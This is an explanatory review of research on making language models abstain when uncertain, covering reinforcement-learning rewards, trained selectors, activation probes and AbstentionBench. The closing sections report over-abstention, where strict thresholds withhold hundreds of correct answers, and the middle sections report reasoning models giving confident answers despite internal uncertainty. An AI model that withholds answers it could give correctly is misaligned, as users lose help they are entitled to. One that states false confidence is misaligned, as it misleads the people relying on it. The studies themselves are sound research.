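Developers have made systems more cautious either by changing the model that answers or by leaving it unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which answers to release. According to Terven and colleagues, *R-Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge, *SaySelf* (2024) used reinforcement learning to improve the confidence that models state, and *TruthRL* (2026) gave different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors.

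Terven and colleagues tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, the prompt stated a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the reward was the τ-based score. They trained four variants on 504 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In one variant, the threshold in the prompt varied but the reward always used τ = 0.75.

To train the selector, the researchers had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 training questions. A copy of the model with a small set of extra trainable weights learned to predict whether each answer was correct. The researchers calibrated its output on 500 other questions, and the system released an answer only if the estimated probability that it was correct exceeded τ. They compared the selector with a simpler filter that used the original model's true-or-false judgement, calibrated on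 the same 500 questions.

The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. The table shows results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used during reinforcement learning. Coverage and utility are averages over the two thresholds, and selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers given at both.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA utility | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open utility |
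|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, τ stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. Its utility was 0.018 higher (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and correcting the grades of the reviewed responses hardly changed this difference. The selector also ranked answers better, with an AUROC for errors of 0.852 compared with 0.779. Refitting the filter with the selector's 8,000 training labels did not help, so the gain came from learning a new score and not just from having more labels to calibrate the old one.

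Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did, but the comparisons between variants were inconclusive. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised average utility by 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084, but utility fell in one of the three training runs.

The training algorithm may explain part of this. It compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, a higher τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels the change. The model can learn the effect of τ only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this caused the variation between runs. They also used a small training budget, so reinforcement learning may work better with more data or a different design.

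### Confidence from internal activations

Other recent selectors use the model's internal activations. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained small classifiers on these activations to predict whether an answer was right. They scored each method by its average utility over all thresholds, where 1 means trusting every correct answer and no wrong one. The average score across six language models for choosing the right software tool was 0.53 with the answer's probability, 0.78 after recalibration, and up to 0.88 with activations. For summaries of scientific papers, using activations scored barely higher than recalibration (0.78 compared with 0.77).

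A system can also abstain partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at every token of a worked solution, the probability that the final answer will be right. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns τ. The system stops when the estimated probability falls below τ. Subtracting τ from all three rewards gives the τ-based score.

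On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 16% when it answered everything. At 10% coverage, the method raised accuracy to 64%, compared with 34% for the baselines. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Stopping early also reduces computation, but it can cut off a solution that starts badly and would have ended up correct. The proof that stopping early never lowers the expected reward assumes that the probability estimates are exact.

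### New thresholds and new subjects

Raising the stated threshold should make a behaviourally calibrated model answer less often and more accurately. Terven and colleagues tested this by giving each system the same 200 TriviaQA questions at six thresholds. The table shows coverage and selective risk at four of them, including two (0.85 and 0.95) that were not used in the reinforcement learning.

| Threshold τ | Original model | Best reinforcement-learning variant | Trained selector |
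|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0%, 44.2% wrong | 29.8%, 26.8% wrong | 45.7%, 16.1% wrong |
| 0.75 | 78.0%, 44.2% wrong | 30.3%, 27.5% wrong | 33.5%, 10.9% wrong |
| 0.85 | 77.0%, 44.8% wrong | 28.8%, 26.6% wrong | 18.8%, 7.1% wrong |
| 0.95 | 75.0%, 43.3% wrong | 24.5%, 24.5% wrong | 1.3%, 0% wrong |

Changing the threshold τ in the prompt had almost no effect on the original model. The reinforcement-learning variant declined to answer more often overall, but the threshold had little effect on it either. On the full test set, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered its coverage by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the variant whose reward never depended on the stated threshold. The selector's coverage had to fall as τ rose, because the system applies τ directly to the selector's estimates, but those estimates were also good enough to keep accuracy above τ at every threshold.

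The selector did not do as well on NQ-Open. It still ranked answers better than the filter did (AUROC 0.787 compared with 0.648), but at τ = 0.85 only 66% of its released answers were correct. It had been calibrated only on TriviaQA. Always abstaining would have given a higher utility, although exact matching may have made the selector look worse than it was. After corrections to the reviewed responses, its average utility was −0.004, with an interval that included zero. The NQ-Open test did not allow the selector to use examples from a second dataset, which helped the question-answering selector trained by Kamath and colleagues, or labelled batches of each new kind of data, which SHIFT-JEV uses to set its thresholds.

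In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested the effect of removing evidence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and stated its confidence. With about 18 frames per video, a threshold on that confidence cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage. With only 6 frames, the median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence. Ortiz's figures support a more favourable conclusion, because with the same threshold the error rate stayed at about 9% while coverage fell to 53.7%, which is how a selective system should respond to harder inputs.

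### Questions that have no answer

The questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open all have reference answers, so abstaining on them indicates a lack of knowledge. Other questions call for abstention regardless of the model's knowledge, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given.

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets into a benchmark called AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary details, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting everything from a mathematics problem except its final question. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or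 pointing out what is missing.

One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Its main measure was recall, the share of questions a model declined to answer out of those it should have declined. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Larger models were hardly better. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall.

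Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. In two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had raised accuracy. Allowing one of the models more reasoning before its answer also raised accuracy, while abstention stayed level or fell. With OpenAI's o1, changing the amount of reasoning gave mixed results.

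The uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not.

The reward is a likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints, through its stages of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. Such training normally uses problems with known answers, so the model is not rewarded for recognising unanswerable ones. The τ-based score would penalise definite answers to unanswerable questions, but only if the training data include such questions. Kang and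 colleagues and Terven and colleagues trained and tested on answerable questions, so their results do not show whether caution learned on those questions carries over to unanswerable ones.

Figures for newer models are scarce. OpenAI said in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, but a model can achieve that by knowing more without abstaining any better. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 scored 57% on Artificial Analysis's 2026 test of factual knowledge, the highest accuracy at the time, and gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right. If that is accurate, it abstained on only about 5% of all questions, and its average utility at τ = 0.75 would be about −0.14.

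### Abstaining too often

A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall on AbstentionBench, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall without lowering precision much, in both ordinary and reasoning models.

The precision of abstention depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 91% of its abstentions are on unanswerable questions. If only 5% are unanswerable, which may be closer to everyday use, the figure drops to 34%, so most of its abstentions are on questions that have an answer.

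Strict thresholds can also withhold many correct answers. At τ = 0.85, the calibrated filter tested by Terven and colleagues released only two of its 2,000 TriviaQA answers. Both were correct, but the filter withheld at least 900 other correct answers. At the same threshold, the selector released about 420 answers, roughly 370 of them correct, but still withheld more correct answers than it released.
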